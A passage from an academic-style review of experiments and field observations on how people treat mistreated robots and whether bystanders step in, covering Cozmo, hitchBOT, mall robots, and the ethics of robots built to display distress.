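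This makes the 94% figure weaker evidence that participants objected to how the man was behaving, because nearly all of them would still have set Cozmo upright if they had only wanted to tidy up. Their spoken comments are better evidence, but only a little over half of the participants made any.

Other researchers have told people to hit a robot and measured how long they hesitated, on the theory that a long delay shows they see the robot as a social being. Riddoch and Cross argue in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* that researchers should also ask more open questions. The answers in the table support them, since the length of a delay doesn't show whether someone feels sorry for the robot or worries about paying for it.

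Of the 21 people who said they had not intervened, five saw no compelling reason to, for example because Cozmo was "just a toy". Five said it was not their place, and three did not want to correct a stranger. Three suspected that the man was part of the experiment or thought the researchers wanted to see natural behaviour. One person was afraid of being judged for caring about a robot, and another assumed that somebody else was watching.

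One participant who thought it was not their place wrote that how someone treats an object is "their own business". But Cozmo did not belong to the confederate, and another participant described it as "not his to break". The experiment is therefore better evidence about case A than about case B, where the man is beating his own robot.

### Robots that react to another robot's abuse

In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (2020), Connolly, Mocz and colleagues tested whether other robots could encourage a person to step in. Each of the 30 participants built structures out of wooden blocks with a confederate and three Cozmo robots. One robot, marked in yellow, occasionally made mistakes. The confederate responded by calling it "stupid", pushing its head down, shaking it and throwing it across the table, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans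 from Abusing Other Robots?* Each time, the yellow robot displayed a sad face and shut down for 10 seconds. For half the participants, the other two robots turned toward it and displayed sadness, while for the other half they did nothing.

The researchers classified interventions as strong or weak. Strong ones included physically blocking the abuse, taking steps to prevent it, telling the confederate to stop, and making him question what he was doing, for example by saying "You hurt its feelings". Weak ones included checking on the robot by touching it after the abuse, or telling it "It's OK yellow". Most of the people who quietly put Cozmo back on its wheels in Tan and colleagues' experiment would have counted as weak interveners under this scheme.

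According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Humans Abusing Sad Robots Subject of New Study* (2020), nine of 15 people intervened strongly when the other robots displayed sadness. Only three of 15 intervened when the other robots did not react, presumably by the same measure. Most of those who acted told the confederate off, and one took the robot off the table. So some people will confront an abuser directly, though nobody did in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

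The difference between nine and three is large, but the groups were small. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.06 on those counts alone. If the robots' sadness had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the difference. When the other robots displayed sadness, the researcher remarked that they "looked sad for him". Some participants may have responded more to this remark than to the robots, since it drew attention to the abuse and gave them a chance to comment on it.

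Connolly and colleagues found that both groups reported similar levels of empathy for the yellow robot and thought it had suffered similar mistreatment. If the other robots' sadness worked by making people feel more sorry for the victim, we would expect this to show up in their answers. The researchers offered IEEE Spectrum several possible explanations:

- People may have felt empathy without noticing it.
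- The sad robots may have made the confederate seem like an outsider to the group, which would make it easier to oppose him.
- The robots that did nothing may have discouraged people from acting by making silence seem normal.

Perhaps people stepped in less often in the other group because the two inactive robots did not react to the abuse, and the sad robots did not encourage anyone. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which the yellow robot is the only robot in the room. If people then intervened about as often as they did with the sad robots, the inactive robots would be the likelier cause of the difference.

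People who did not intervene gave reasons much like those in the earlier experiment. Six thought that the robots had no feelings or that the abuse would not break the yellow one. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the man, and two worried about disrupting the task.

A robot's mistakes can also reduce people's sympathy for it. In a pilot version, the yellow robot accidentally destroyed something that the participant and the confederate had built. After seeing the confederate abuse it, one participant mildly mistreated a robot too. The researchers then changed the script to make the yellow robot's mistakes less serious. Their results therefore apply to a slightly clumsy robot, and fewer people might defend one that ruins their work or blocks their way.

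### Verbal abuse in front of a group

*This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) reports a live study in which several people witnessed the same abuse. Groups of three or four participants and a confederate discussed which supplies to save from a shipwreck, then gave their choices to either a NAO robot or a computer with a similar face on its screen. The machine always recorded two answers wrongly and apologised. For half of the 80 participants, the confederate responded with condescending remarks, such as that the robot was stupid and that they should have just written the answers down.

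Participants who saw him do this to the robot felt more sympathy than those who saw him do it to the computer, though the sympathy was mild at most. When the survey defined mistreatment as behaviour meant to damage, insult or belittle, they also rated the robot's mistreatment as worse. An earlier question asked whether the machine had been mistreated but didn't define the word, and the differences in answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

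Carlson and colleagues measured opinions and reported no interventions, so we cannot know from their study whether anyone spoke up. They concluded that they could not tell whether people accepted the mistreatment. Their analysis also treated participants as independent, although people in the same group had watched the scene together. One person's laugh or frown could have influenced everyone else at the table, so the 80 answers are weaker evidence than answers from 80 people who watched alone.

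Much of the newer research does not give people a chance to intervene. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robots being mistreated. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) combines physiological measurements with surveys and written reflections. Such studies can reach more people and compare more kinds of robot, but a viewer who feels protective of a robot in a video does not have to confront anyone.

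### Would people do the same for a human?

Tan and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which peers stepped in on their own in 20 to 25% of bullying episodes. The gap between that rate and their own 94% doesn't show that people are more willing to defend toys than children, because a child who defends a classmate opposes the bully and may become his next target. The adults in the laboratory could pick up Cozmo without opposing anyone, and they would probably never see the man again.

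The percentages also measure different things. The 1999 figure is a share of episodes, while Tan and colleagues counted individual witnesses. Suppose ten children watch every episode, and one of them steps in during a quarter of the episodes. Then victims get help 25% of the time, but each child steps in only 2.5% of the time on average.

A fair comparison would have the confederate insult and shove a person in the same room, with the same task and the same number of witnesses. None of these three live experiments did this, and Carlson and colleagues name the lack of a human victim as a limitation. The nearest evidence comes from hypothetical cases. Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, found that most people described bullying as wrong whether the victim was a robot or a human, but were less willing to intervene for a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in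 *The morality of abusing a robot*, found no significant difference between robot and human victims when people judged the morality of abuse in videos. So people may disapprove of both kinds of abuse but think that only the abuse of a human is worth a confrontation.

Because of the bystander effect, both Cozmo experiments could overestimate how often people would intervene on a busy street. Each had only one human witness, who could not leave the problem to someone else, though one person still assumed that somebody else was watching. According to IEEE Spectrum, bystanders in public places are unreliable defenders even of robots that beg for help.

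### From what people do to what they ought to do

The experiments cannot establish whether witnesses have a duty to help, because people often fail to do what they ought to and also do many kind things they have no duty to do. Three people left Cozmo on its side, and they did not do wrong just because everyone else picked it up. Nobody told the confederate to stop, but someone may still have had a duty to.

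But experiments can inform some premises in arguments about duty. Most people set a small robot upright within seconds, so helping it was easy. This meets the condition that helping should not be a significant burden, at least when the robot is a toy and the abuser does not threaten anyone. Helping could be much harder and more dangerous for a passer-by who found a heavy delivery robot on its side with a drunk man standing over it.

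Another condition is that helping should be likely to succeed. Tan and colleagues' experiment could not show whether an objection would have stopped the abuse, because the confederate followed his script whatever participants said. Tan and colleagues cite a 2001 study of elementary school children in which peer intervention, aggressive or not, stopped over half of bullying situations. A man mistreating a robot might stop even more readily than a school bully, because he has less invested in it, or he might refuse because he thinks the objection is silly.

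Some of the reasons people gave for staying silent are better than others. Not knowing the man is a reasonable ground for caution, since a stranger may react badly. Embarrassment about caring for a robot is a weaker excuse if frightened children are nearby. Someone who thinks a toy cannot be harmed may be right, and if so, he had no duty to the robot.

### Displayed distress as manipulation

Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both Cozmo experiments and leads the Yale group behind the second, wants robots to be able to get help from the people around them. She told IEEE Spectrum that expressing sadness and shutting down for a few seconds works better for a mistreated robot than reacting more emotionally or not at all. She also suggested that robots in public places could motivate bystanders to help.

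A robot's displays of distress can change what people do. In experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University, some participants could choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds* reports that they were more likely to choose the boring task if the robot made pitiful noises. These participants were deciding whether to shake the robot themselves, but the noises could presumably affect witnesses too. According to heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*, robots that whine, tremble and make sad eyes can emotionally manipulate people.

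The objection is that a company that builds a robot to act distressed is using people's compassion to protect its property. It can do this without deceiving anyone, since people can react to a robot's cries even when they know it is a machine. The people who step in face the awkwardness and any danger, while the company saves money on repairs and security.

Defenders of such robots can reply that the displays protect people as well as property. Yale Daily News notes that calming these situations benefits people who could accidentally get hurt while attacking a robot. Vázquez adds that robots cannot help people as intended if others are hostile towards them. A hospital robot that gets knocked over may be carrying medicine a patient needs, and few people would object to simulated sadness if it helped get the medicine delivered.

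This reply shows that stopping the abuse can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the robot has to act hurt. A car alarm protects property by making an unpleasant noise, without making the car seem to be in pain. A robot could likewise announce that it may break and that staff are on their way. If such a warning worked about as well, giving the robot sad eyes would be hard to justify. Neither Cozmo experiment compared displayed distress with a plain warning.

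Shutting down may be a more honest signal, because the robot really stops working. But in both experiments the robot displayed sadness before it shut down, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the shutdown alone. Researchers could test this by having the robot switch off without changing its expression.

The appeal to safety also has to consider the witness's safety. The confederate who abused the robot in these experiments was never going to hurt anyone, but a man who attacks a security robot at night might. A robot that prompts witnesses to call for help puts them in less danger than one that prompts them to confront the attacker, and its designers can choose which response to encourage.

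Vázquez has also suggested that robots could help with bullying among humans. A classroom robot might display sadness when one child torments another, to prompt classmates to step in. Its sadness would be as artificial as Cozmo's, but the complaint about manipulation would be weaker, because there would be a real victim and the children would be helping her instead of a company.

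## What the public judges wrong in video studies and surveys

Videos and written scenarios cannot show whether people would step in, as staged experiments can, but they let researchers study abuse that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. As Bartneck and Keijsers point out, no ethics board would let researchers kick a participant, and physical abuse could destroy a costly robot. In most of these studies, researchers ask participants how they feel and how wrong they think the abuse is. In a few, they also ask what participants would do or what the law should be.

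### Three robots and three kinds of abuse

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* reports an online experiment with 201 people. Each watched one of three publicly available videos, edited to about 35 seconds. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, which kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Software tracked viewers' facial expressions through their webcams, and afterwards the viewers rated their feelings and answered open questions. The table gives the average scores.

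| Measure | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid reported significantly more anger than those who saw the spider. For guilt, only the difference between the two-legged robot and the spider is clearly significant. The difference between the humanoid and the spider is significant according to the paper's text, but only a trend according to its table. That difference is 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.04, so the humanoid may not have made people feel any guiltier than the spider.

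The researchers interpret guilt as discomfort at having watched the abuse passively. That would be relevant to bystanders, since people often feel guilty when they think they should have acted. But these viewers were watching a recording and could not have intervened. The guilt scale also included shame, and one viewer felt "ashamed to be a part of the human race". People can be ashamed of what others did without believing that they should have stopped it.

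The facial results look different from the ratings. The software counted angry expressions that lasted less than a second and found significantly more of them among people watching the two-legged robot than in either other group. This group also rated its robot the eeriest. The researchers had asked whether the uncanny valley, the unease that nearly human robots can cause, would make people less protective, and concluded that it did not. They suggest that people react strongly to an ambiguous robot because they have no familiar way to judge how it is treated. But even this group averaged fewer than one angry expression for every two viewers, so a few expressive people could account for much of the difference.

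A bigger problem is that the videos differed in more than the robots' appearance. Several viewers thought the spider's legs were being broken as a test, while in the other two videos people laughed while kicking the robots. Anger at the laughter could produce the same pattern of ratings even if a human-like body made no difference. To isolate the effect of appearance, researchers would need to show the same person doing the same thing to each robot.

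The paper nonetheless recommends giving human-like features to robots that work where abuse is likely. Flattery would recommend the opposite, since he wants robots to look as little like feeling beings as possible. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the paper's advice, because it measured how viewers felt, not whether a human-like body deters abusers or leads anyone to help the robot.

### From property to character

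In their written answers, people who saw the spider mostly discussed whether it could feel and who owned it. One wrote, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." Others thought it wasteful to destroy a working machine. People who saw the two-legged robot were more likely to describe bullying and to criticise the character of the people kicking it. One person who saw the humanoid wrote, "It's still a toaster," but some compared its treatment to torturing an animal.

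These viewers arrived at several of the philosophers' arguments by themselves. Some said, much as Sparrow does, that enjoying the abuse of something that cannot fight back is a moral failing. Others predicted that people who abuse robots will go on to abuse living beings. The change from property to character was one of emphasis, since a few people who saw the spider also worried about this spillover. The viewers had no more evidence for spillover than Darling or Levy did, so the fact that many people find the argument persuasive doesn't show that it is true.

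People who saw the two-legged robot also said that individuals, companies and government should share responsibility for how people treat robots. But the survey's question about responsibility gave those three as examples, so we should not read much into viewers listing them.

The comparisons with animals are also hard to interpret. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* calls the third robot a humanoid when describing the experiment, but an animal-like, four-legged machine when discussing the answers. In their January 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues identify it as a Unitree G1, a humanoid. If it was a humanoid, an animal-like shape can't explain why viewers compared it to animals. They may have chosen animals as the most familiar example of something that can be wronged but is not a person.

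### Moral outlook

The two papers almost certainly describe the same participants. Both report 201 people, including 107 men and 93 women, with a mean age of 43.60 and a mean anger score of 3.77. The January paper is therefore a further analysis of the same data, not independent confirmation.

Yang and colleagues used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements rest on several basic concerns. For each person, they subtracted the average score for loyalty, authority and purity from the average score for care and fairness. They called the result "progressivism" and divided people at the midpoint into high and low groups.

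The two groups differed significantly only in how willing they were to be physically near the robot. Progressivism did not significantly change the effect of the robot's type on anger or the other ratings. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human likeness determines whether people care about it, and that people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it.

The claim about reasoning depends on the researchers' reading of the written answers. Among less progressive people who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid, about 40% supported some form of protection and 60% opposed it. More progressive people who saw the same robots often said that protection should depend on future developments, such as robots becoming sentient or living with families. Yang and colleagues don't give the same percentages for the more progressive group, so we can't tell which group favoured protection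 more.

### When the victim is human

To compare robot and human victims fairly, researchers need to show the same abuse of both. Bartneck and Keijsers used footage from Corridor Digital, a company that had filmed people tormenting an actor and then used computer graphics to replace him with Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The researchers cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them, people insulted, taunted, kicked or shot the victim, and in the other two the victim fought back.

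Their analysis included 127 people, 59 of whom saw the human victim and 68 the robot. After each clip, viewers rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) through "unacceptable" (2), "frowned upon" (3) and "discretionary" (4) to "required" (7). Abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53. The difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.10 to 0.36 points. People may still have judged the two differently, but a large gap is unlikely.

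Viewers rated the abuse of the human surprisingly leniently, given that some clips showed people firing a gun at him. They may have sensed that he was an actor and nobody was really hurting him. Bartneck and Keijsers excluded people who called the clips unrealistic, which removed 23 from the human group and 11 from the robot group, but others may have had milder doubts. If so, the study understates how much worse people think it is to abuse a human than a robot.

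Viewers judged the robot more harshly than the human when the victim fought back. They gave the human's retaliation an average of 3.74, close to "discretionary", and the robot's 2.99, or "frowned upon", although the movements were identical. They also saw the robot's response as more abusive, which statistically accounted for the difference. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right of self-defence. People may also expect robots to be less emotional, or be influenced by films in which machines rise up against humanity.

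Bartneck and Keijsers think, given these results, that viewers more likely condemned the abuse because they saw the robot as human-like than because they objected to abuse itself. The results seem to support the opposite conclusion at least as well. A viewer who saw the robot as a human-like victim should have excused its retaliation much as she excused the man's. But if she mainly objected to the bullies' behaviour, she could condemn it without thinking that the robot had any interests to defend.

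Viewers in Sanoubari and colleagues' study were less willing to intervene for a robot than for a human, and they associated the robot's mistreatment less strongly with bullying. They also used different forms of moral disengagement in the two cases, meaning ways of persuading themselves that their usual standards did not apply. For example, a viewer might tell herself that a robot feels nothing, but she could not use that excuse for a child.

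### Who finds robot abuse distressing

The argument that robot abuse harms onlookers needs evidence of how it affects them. *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* (Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues, 2022) analysed the reactions of 417 people to 11-second videos of a man attacking a victim. He thrust the victim against a table, put a plastic bag over the victim's head and then tightened a rope around the neck. The victim was a man, a woman, or a NAO robot with a male or female name and appearance. The participants' average age was 21, and 90% identified as Hispanic.

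People who saw the robot attacked reported distress, but less distress, empathy and sympathy than people who saw a human attacked. Participants were more distressed when the victim, human or robot, appeared female rather than male. Men found the robot's abuse funnier than other participants did, and funnier than men found the abuse of a human.

A robot does not breathe, so a bag over its head cannot suffocate it. Viewers were presumably reacting to what the scene depicted, as we would expect from Sweeney's comparison with fictional characters. The study measured their feelings right after the video, so it cannot test her claim that such distress soon fades.

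People who had experienced psychological aggression in the past year were more distressed. This may strengthen the case for objecting in public, because a witness cannot tell which other onlookers have been victims. But the finding is one of many correlations the researchers examined, and in a later version of the paper, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2023) call the study exploratory.

Watching abuse might also change how onlookers behave. CX Today's *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* reports research on customers who see someone else mistreat a service robot. Some may copy the rudeness, while others may feel empathy and become more considerate. If both reactions are common, the overall effect on a shop or hospital could be good or bad.

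### Seeing a mind in a robot

People may infer that a robot can feel from the fact that someone abuses it, whereas the capacity-based account says we should first ask whether it can feel and then decide whether abusing it wrongs it. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) reports that in earlier experiments by Ward and colleagues, people credited a robot with more capacity for pain when a story described someone harming it. The proposed explanation is that people expect a moral act to involve both someone who does it and someone who experiences it, so when they see what looks like cruelty, they tend to assume there is a victim.

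Tanibe and colleagues tested whether kindness works the same way. They asked 129 people in Japan, mostly young, to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. In different versions of the story, the participant either repaired the robot, just moved it to the next room, or watched the relative do one of these things.

People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also gave it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, though no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Imagining a relative repairing it had no such effects. The small sample consisted of acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants. The evidence for a difference between helping and watching was weaker for moral rights than for pleasure.

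If the effect is real, a passer-by who frees the delivery robot stuck in snow in case C might feel that it was pleased and that she was right to help it for its own sake. Someone who only watched would be less likely to think so. But the robot would be the same in both cases, so her impression would not be good evidence that it benefited.

In an online experiment for *Pay Them No Mind* (2021), Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel told 193 people directly whether a robot had a mind. The participants also read about someone mistreating the robot, for example by insulting it or playing with its power supply. Those told that the robot could think and feel condemned the treatment slightly more, with an average score of 3.27 compared with 2.96 for the others. One of the five items in this score asked whether they would intervene, but the researchers did not report those answers separately.

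In a second experiment, 67 people spent about ten minutes with Vector, a small companion robot that expresses itself through chirps and animated eyes. They followed a list of commands that included calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. The researchers had told some participants that Vector had a mind, and these participants again condemned mistreatment more. Each participant then chose one of four reviews to display beside Vector at an open day. Two of the reviews were condescending, and one of those called Vector "just a silly little robot".

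Believing that Vector had a mind did not make people significantly less likely to choose a condescending review. In an unplanned analysis, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose one. This may reflect a poor test rather than hypocrisy. One of the condescending reviews also called Vector "an adorable robot companion", so people may have picked it because they liked the robot. Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone meant to humiliate Vector. Their warning that moral ratings may not predict behaviour is still sensible, since people can rate abuse as wrong without giving anything up.

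### Stories about robots and their rights

Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether it should be one, and whether people perceive it as one. She studied only the last. Her 442 participants roughly matched the US population in age, sex, race and political ideology. Each watched one of three robots introduce itself as Ray, then wrote short stories about people treating it well or badly in particular ways, such as caring for it, being unfair to it or being loyal to it.

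In several of the stories, bystanders freed Ray when it was stuck or gave it directions. In one, a person cut in front of Ray in a queue because Ray was "not real", and another stepped in to defend it. Another participant imagined people signing petitions for laws against exploiting robots. Helping Ray, defending it and signing petitions are all positive duties, if they are duties at all, and they include public action as well as help for a single robot. Other participants gave uploading a video of a car smashing into Ray as an example of betrayal.

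People also adapted familiar moral ideas to machines. They thought it would be unfair to deny Ray a power outlet or to treat it in a way that broke its warranty. Banks found that people often saw good treatment as including the robot in human society and bad treatment as reducing it to an object.

The stories are evidence of what people can imagine, which may be quite different from what they believe. Banks asked participants to describe Ray being harmed or treated with kindness, so they had to write as though this were possible. Banks also excluded any answer that completely rejected the premise, so a reply that nobody can be unfair to a machine would not have affected the results.

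People are less generous when researchers ask about rights more directly. Banks reports that people in the United States generally oppose giving robots rights, though some of them may oppose it because they misunderstand legal personhood. Bartneck and Keijsers describe a study by Kahn and colleagues in which children met Robovie, a humanoid robot that protested when an adult shut it in a closet. Just over half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot, for example by shutting it away. The vast majority did not think it should receive wages or a vote, and fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it.

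These answers are consistent, because we can condemn cruelty to a dog and still think people may buy and sell dogs. The wording of a survey also matters, because someone who opposes "robot rights" may be thinking of votes and wages, and could still support a rule against tormenting robots in public.

### From public judgement to obligation

How much these judgements matter depends partly on which account of moral status is correct. On the capacity-based account, a robot that feels nothing would not become a moral patient even if everyone thought it was one. The studies also give reasons not to treat people's impressions as evidence of feeling, because people responded to things that do not make a robot more able to feel. Viewers were more distressed when a robot had a female name and appearance, and people saw more capacity for pleasure in a robot they had imagined repairing.

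On Coeckelbergh's version of the relational account, shared practices help to establish moral status, so public opinion matters more directly. But a survey of private opinions cannot show that a practice exists, because people may condemn abuse in a questionnaire and do nothing about it in the street. Yang and colleagues' participants also disagreed about legal protection, which suggests that no settled norm yet binds a stranger who feels nothing for robots.

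Keijsers and colleagues found that people judged the same behaviour differently depending on what they believed about the robot. They think this supports Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, but the capacity-based account predicts it too. If feeling is what matters, people who believe a robot can feel should condemn its abuse more strongly. The experiment shows that beliefs about minds affect moral judgements, which both sides can accept.

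Public judgement is more useful for working out indirect duties, since people's distress matters whether or not the robot can suffer. A city council deciding how people should behave around robots can reasonably consider its residents' views, but it should still ask whether those views rest on a mistake, such as believing that a whimpering robot is in pain.

Most of these studies are also limited as evidence of what bystanders owe, because someone who calls a kick unacceptable is judging the person who kicked, not the people who walked past. Researchers could collect opinions about bystanders by showing viewers a third person who watches the abuse, does nothing and leaves, then asking whether that person did anything wrong. They could vary whether the victim was a robot, a dog or a child, and whether helping would have been safe.

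## What passers-by do when they meet robots in public

People who meet a robot in the street usually have somewhere else to be and think nobody is studying them. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of how people ordinarily treat robots than laboratory behaviour or survey answers, although researchers cannot control who walks past or what else is going on.

### hitchBOT's journeys

hitchBOT was a talking robot about three feet tall, with a bucket-shaped body and pool noodles for arms. It could not travel by itself, so strangers had to pick it up, drive it part of the way and leave it where someone else might find it. It crossed Canada like this in 2014, then toured Germany and the Netherlands. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, it travelled thousands of miles by relying on the kindness of strangers.

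In the summer of 2015, hitchBOT set out across the United States. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* recounts that it got only about 300 miles. Two weeks into the trip, someone found it abandoned in Philadelphia with its head severed and its arms ripped off. Frauke Zeller, one of its creators, told CNN that this was "quite a setback" and that they had not really expected it. IEEE Spectrum reports that the vandals were apparently adults and that an outpouring of public support followed. Grodzinsky and colleagues later built their argument about developers' responsibility around this robot.

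A single stranger can destroy a robot that depends on many, so a robot's destruction in Philadelphia doesn't show that people there are crueller than Canadians. Suppose that one stranger in 1,000 would destroy the robot, a figure invented for illustration. Its chance of surviving encounters with 1,000 people would be only 37% (0.999^1,000).

The successful journeys are also weak evidence that people are generally kind to robots. hitchBOT needed only one willing driver at each stop, and nobody counted the drivers who went past. Those drivers did nothing wrong by the usual standards, since few people think motorists must pick up even human hitchhikers. The public support after hitchBOT's destruction shows that many people were sorry, but some may have been sorry for its creators. Sympathy after the event also requires much less than stepping in to protect a robot.

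### Children in a shopping mall

Researchers in Japan watched people abuse a robot and could ask them why. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues observed that children often kept obstructing a robot in a public place. Some insulted it, and at times they kicked or punched it. Slap My Bot's *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016) describes how the researchers patrolled a shopping complex in Osaka with Robovie 2, which they operated remotely. When someone stood in its way, it politely asked them to step aside. If they refused, it went in the opposite direction. Children were most likely to block it deliberately when they were in unsupervised groups, and their behaviour often escalated.

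Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and other researchers obtained 23 valid interviews with children who had seriously abused a robot in a mall, including by physical contact. Most of the children had been curious about how the robot would react, or had enjoyed abusing it while thinking of it as human-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

If the children were telling the truth, many of them saw the robot as more than an object when they hit it. This is a problem for the proposal to protect robots by making them more human-like, since a human-like victim may be more fun to torment. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Children who left it alone might have found it at least as human-like, so the interviews cannot show why some children abused it and others did not. Children may also say whatever seems most acceptable when an adult has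 just caught them hitting something.

Brščić and colleagues then built a statistical model of when abuse occurs and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move. The robot used these to predict when children were likely to abuse it and escaped beforehand by moving toward adults. The team reports that this reduced abuse in a real shopping mall.

The strategy relies on bystanders, but they may not have to do anything, because children often behave better when an adult is nearby, even one who is not paying attention. Some adults may also have told the children to stop, but the overall reduction in abuse does not show how often this happened. If an adult's presence is enough, shoppers protect the robot without any effort, and it would be odd to say that they fulfilled a duty by standing there. The children's parents have a clearer responsibility, because they have to teach their children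 how to behave in public and may have to pay for damage.

### Ignoring a robot and stealing its cookies

Adults also treat robots in ways they would not treat a person. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, compared how passers-by on a university campus in New Zealand responded to a man and to a robot. Either a casually dressed man or a NAO robot, 58 centimetres tall and standing on a table, called out to people walking past. The man or robot mentioned having cookies left over from eating with friends and offered the passer-by one. In some versions the offer included two dollars for eating the cookie. A researcher sitting nearby, who looked like a student at his laptop, secretly controlled the robot. The passers-by did not know they were in an experiment.

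The researchers counted people as ignoring the offer only if they clearly showed they had noticed it, for example by looking over or slowing down. They recorded 388 people who ignored the robot and 17 who ignored the man. Their final analysis also included 116 people who responded to the robot and 108 who responded to the man. On these figures, about 77% of those who noticed the robot's offer ignored it, compared with about 14% for the man's. Three people ran away from the robot, and some walked more than ten metres out of their way to avoid it.

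People who stopped accepted cookies from the robot and the man at rates that did not differ significantly. They accepted less often when either one also offered money, because they suspected a catch. Some distrusted whoever had really made the robot's cookies, reasoning that robots do not eat or have friends.

Most of the 388 people probably did nothing wrong, since a robot that feels nothing can't be hurt by being ignored the way a man can. Lebrun and colleagues add that some people may not have realised that the robot was talking to them, or may not have known how to talk to a robot. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that meeting a robot already calls on a person to respond, because most of these people either felt no such call or walked on despite it.

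Others took advantage of the robot. Twenty-one people took cookies without waiting to be offered one, though nobody stole the money. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of these repeatedly pressed its power button. Nobody did anything comparable to the man. These were small offences by at most 30 people, and the cookies were being given away anyway. But the people who pressed the power button were trying to switch off someone else's machine.

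The NAO robot protested by saying "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people quickly left. Most of the others found the protests funny and touched the robot more, until the experimenters came over and told them to stop. This is some evidence that plain speech does not protect a robot very well, which matters for the suggestion that a robot could give a warning instead of looking hurt. However, the robot never said that it might break or that staff were coming. Either warning would have given people a practical reason to stop, whereas a small robot giving orders may seem comical.

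Some people were friendly. Three waved back at the robot, and one woman took a cookie because she thought it was polite to accept. A man returned several times a day to greet it, even though an experimenter had told him that someone else was controlling it. The researchers did not count how many people saw a theft or spoke up about one, so we cannot tell from the study how often witnesses object.

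### Speaking up for a robot

Bystanders sometimes take a robot's side when it merely confuses people. For *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded visitors talking to a Pepper robot at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a large science museum in Paris. They collected 100 interactions in the museum's hall and 100 in an on-site laboratory open to the public.

In one encounter, a man asked the robot Pepper for a joke, but it kept dancing. Two people behind him explained that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. Pepper then told him how to make it stop, but when he followed its instructions, it answered that it wasn't dancing. Everyone laughed, and one onlooker said it was trolling him, treating a malfunction as a deliberate joke.

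In another, a child laughed near the robot, which replied "Excuse me?" because its software had detected sounds but no words. The child protested that she had said nothing. The adults with her told her that Pepper had introduced itself and she should do the same, so she told it her name. They were wrong about why the robot had spoken, but their explanation gave the child something sensible to do next.

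Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that Pepper seemed socially able partly because the people around it kept finding ways to make sense of its behaviour. This fits Coeckelbergh's view that people establish a robot's place in social life through what they say and do together. A child who learns to introduce herself to Pepper may also learn that it is the sort of thing one should be polite to. But the adults were using the robot to teach her manners she would need with people, much as a parent might have a child say goodnight to a teddy bear, so their behaviour does not show that they thought she owed the robot an introduction.

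Nobody was attacking Pepper, and bystanders needed no courage to agree that it had made a joke. Rudaz and Licoppe also selected these episodes to study how bystanders explain a robot's behaviour. Their analysis shows how people do this, but not what share of bystanders would, or whether the same people would defend the robot if someone hit it.

### Helping delivery robots

In most encounters with delivery robots, people seem to neither abuse nor help them. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked alongside the robots, found that people in crowded streets passively accommodated them. Some pedestrians casually opened the lids of robots parked outside restaurants while waiting for food. Street cleaners, couriers and elderly people collecting recyclables also shared the streets with the robots. Someone who works on the same pavement every day may have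 to make way many times, so even stepping aside can become a burden.

The best-known observations of people helping robots come from Tallinn. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, combined street observation with the researcher's own experiences and an analysis of online posts. Dobrosovestnova watched the robots for an hour or two on each of four days in December 2021 and saw five people or groups help. Three freed a robot from snow by clearing a path with a foot or pushing it gently, one moved an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and one pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing. She saw no bullying, though people she calls explorers mildly tested the robots.

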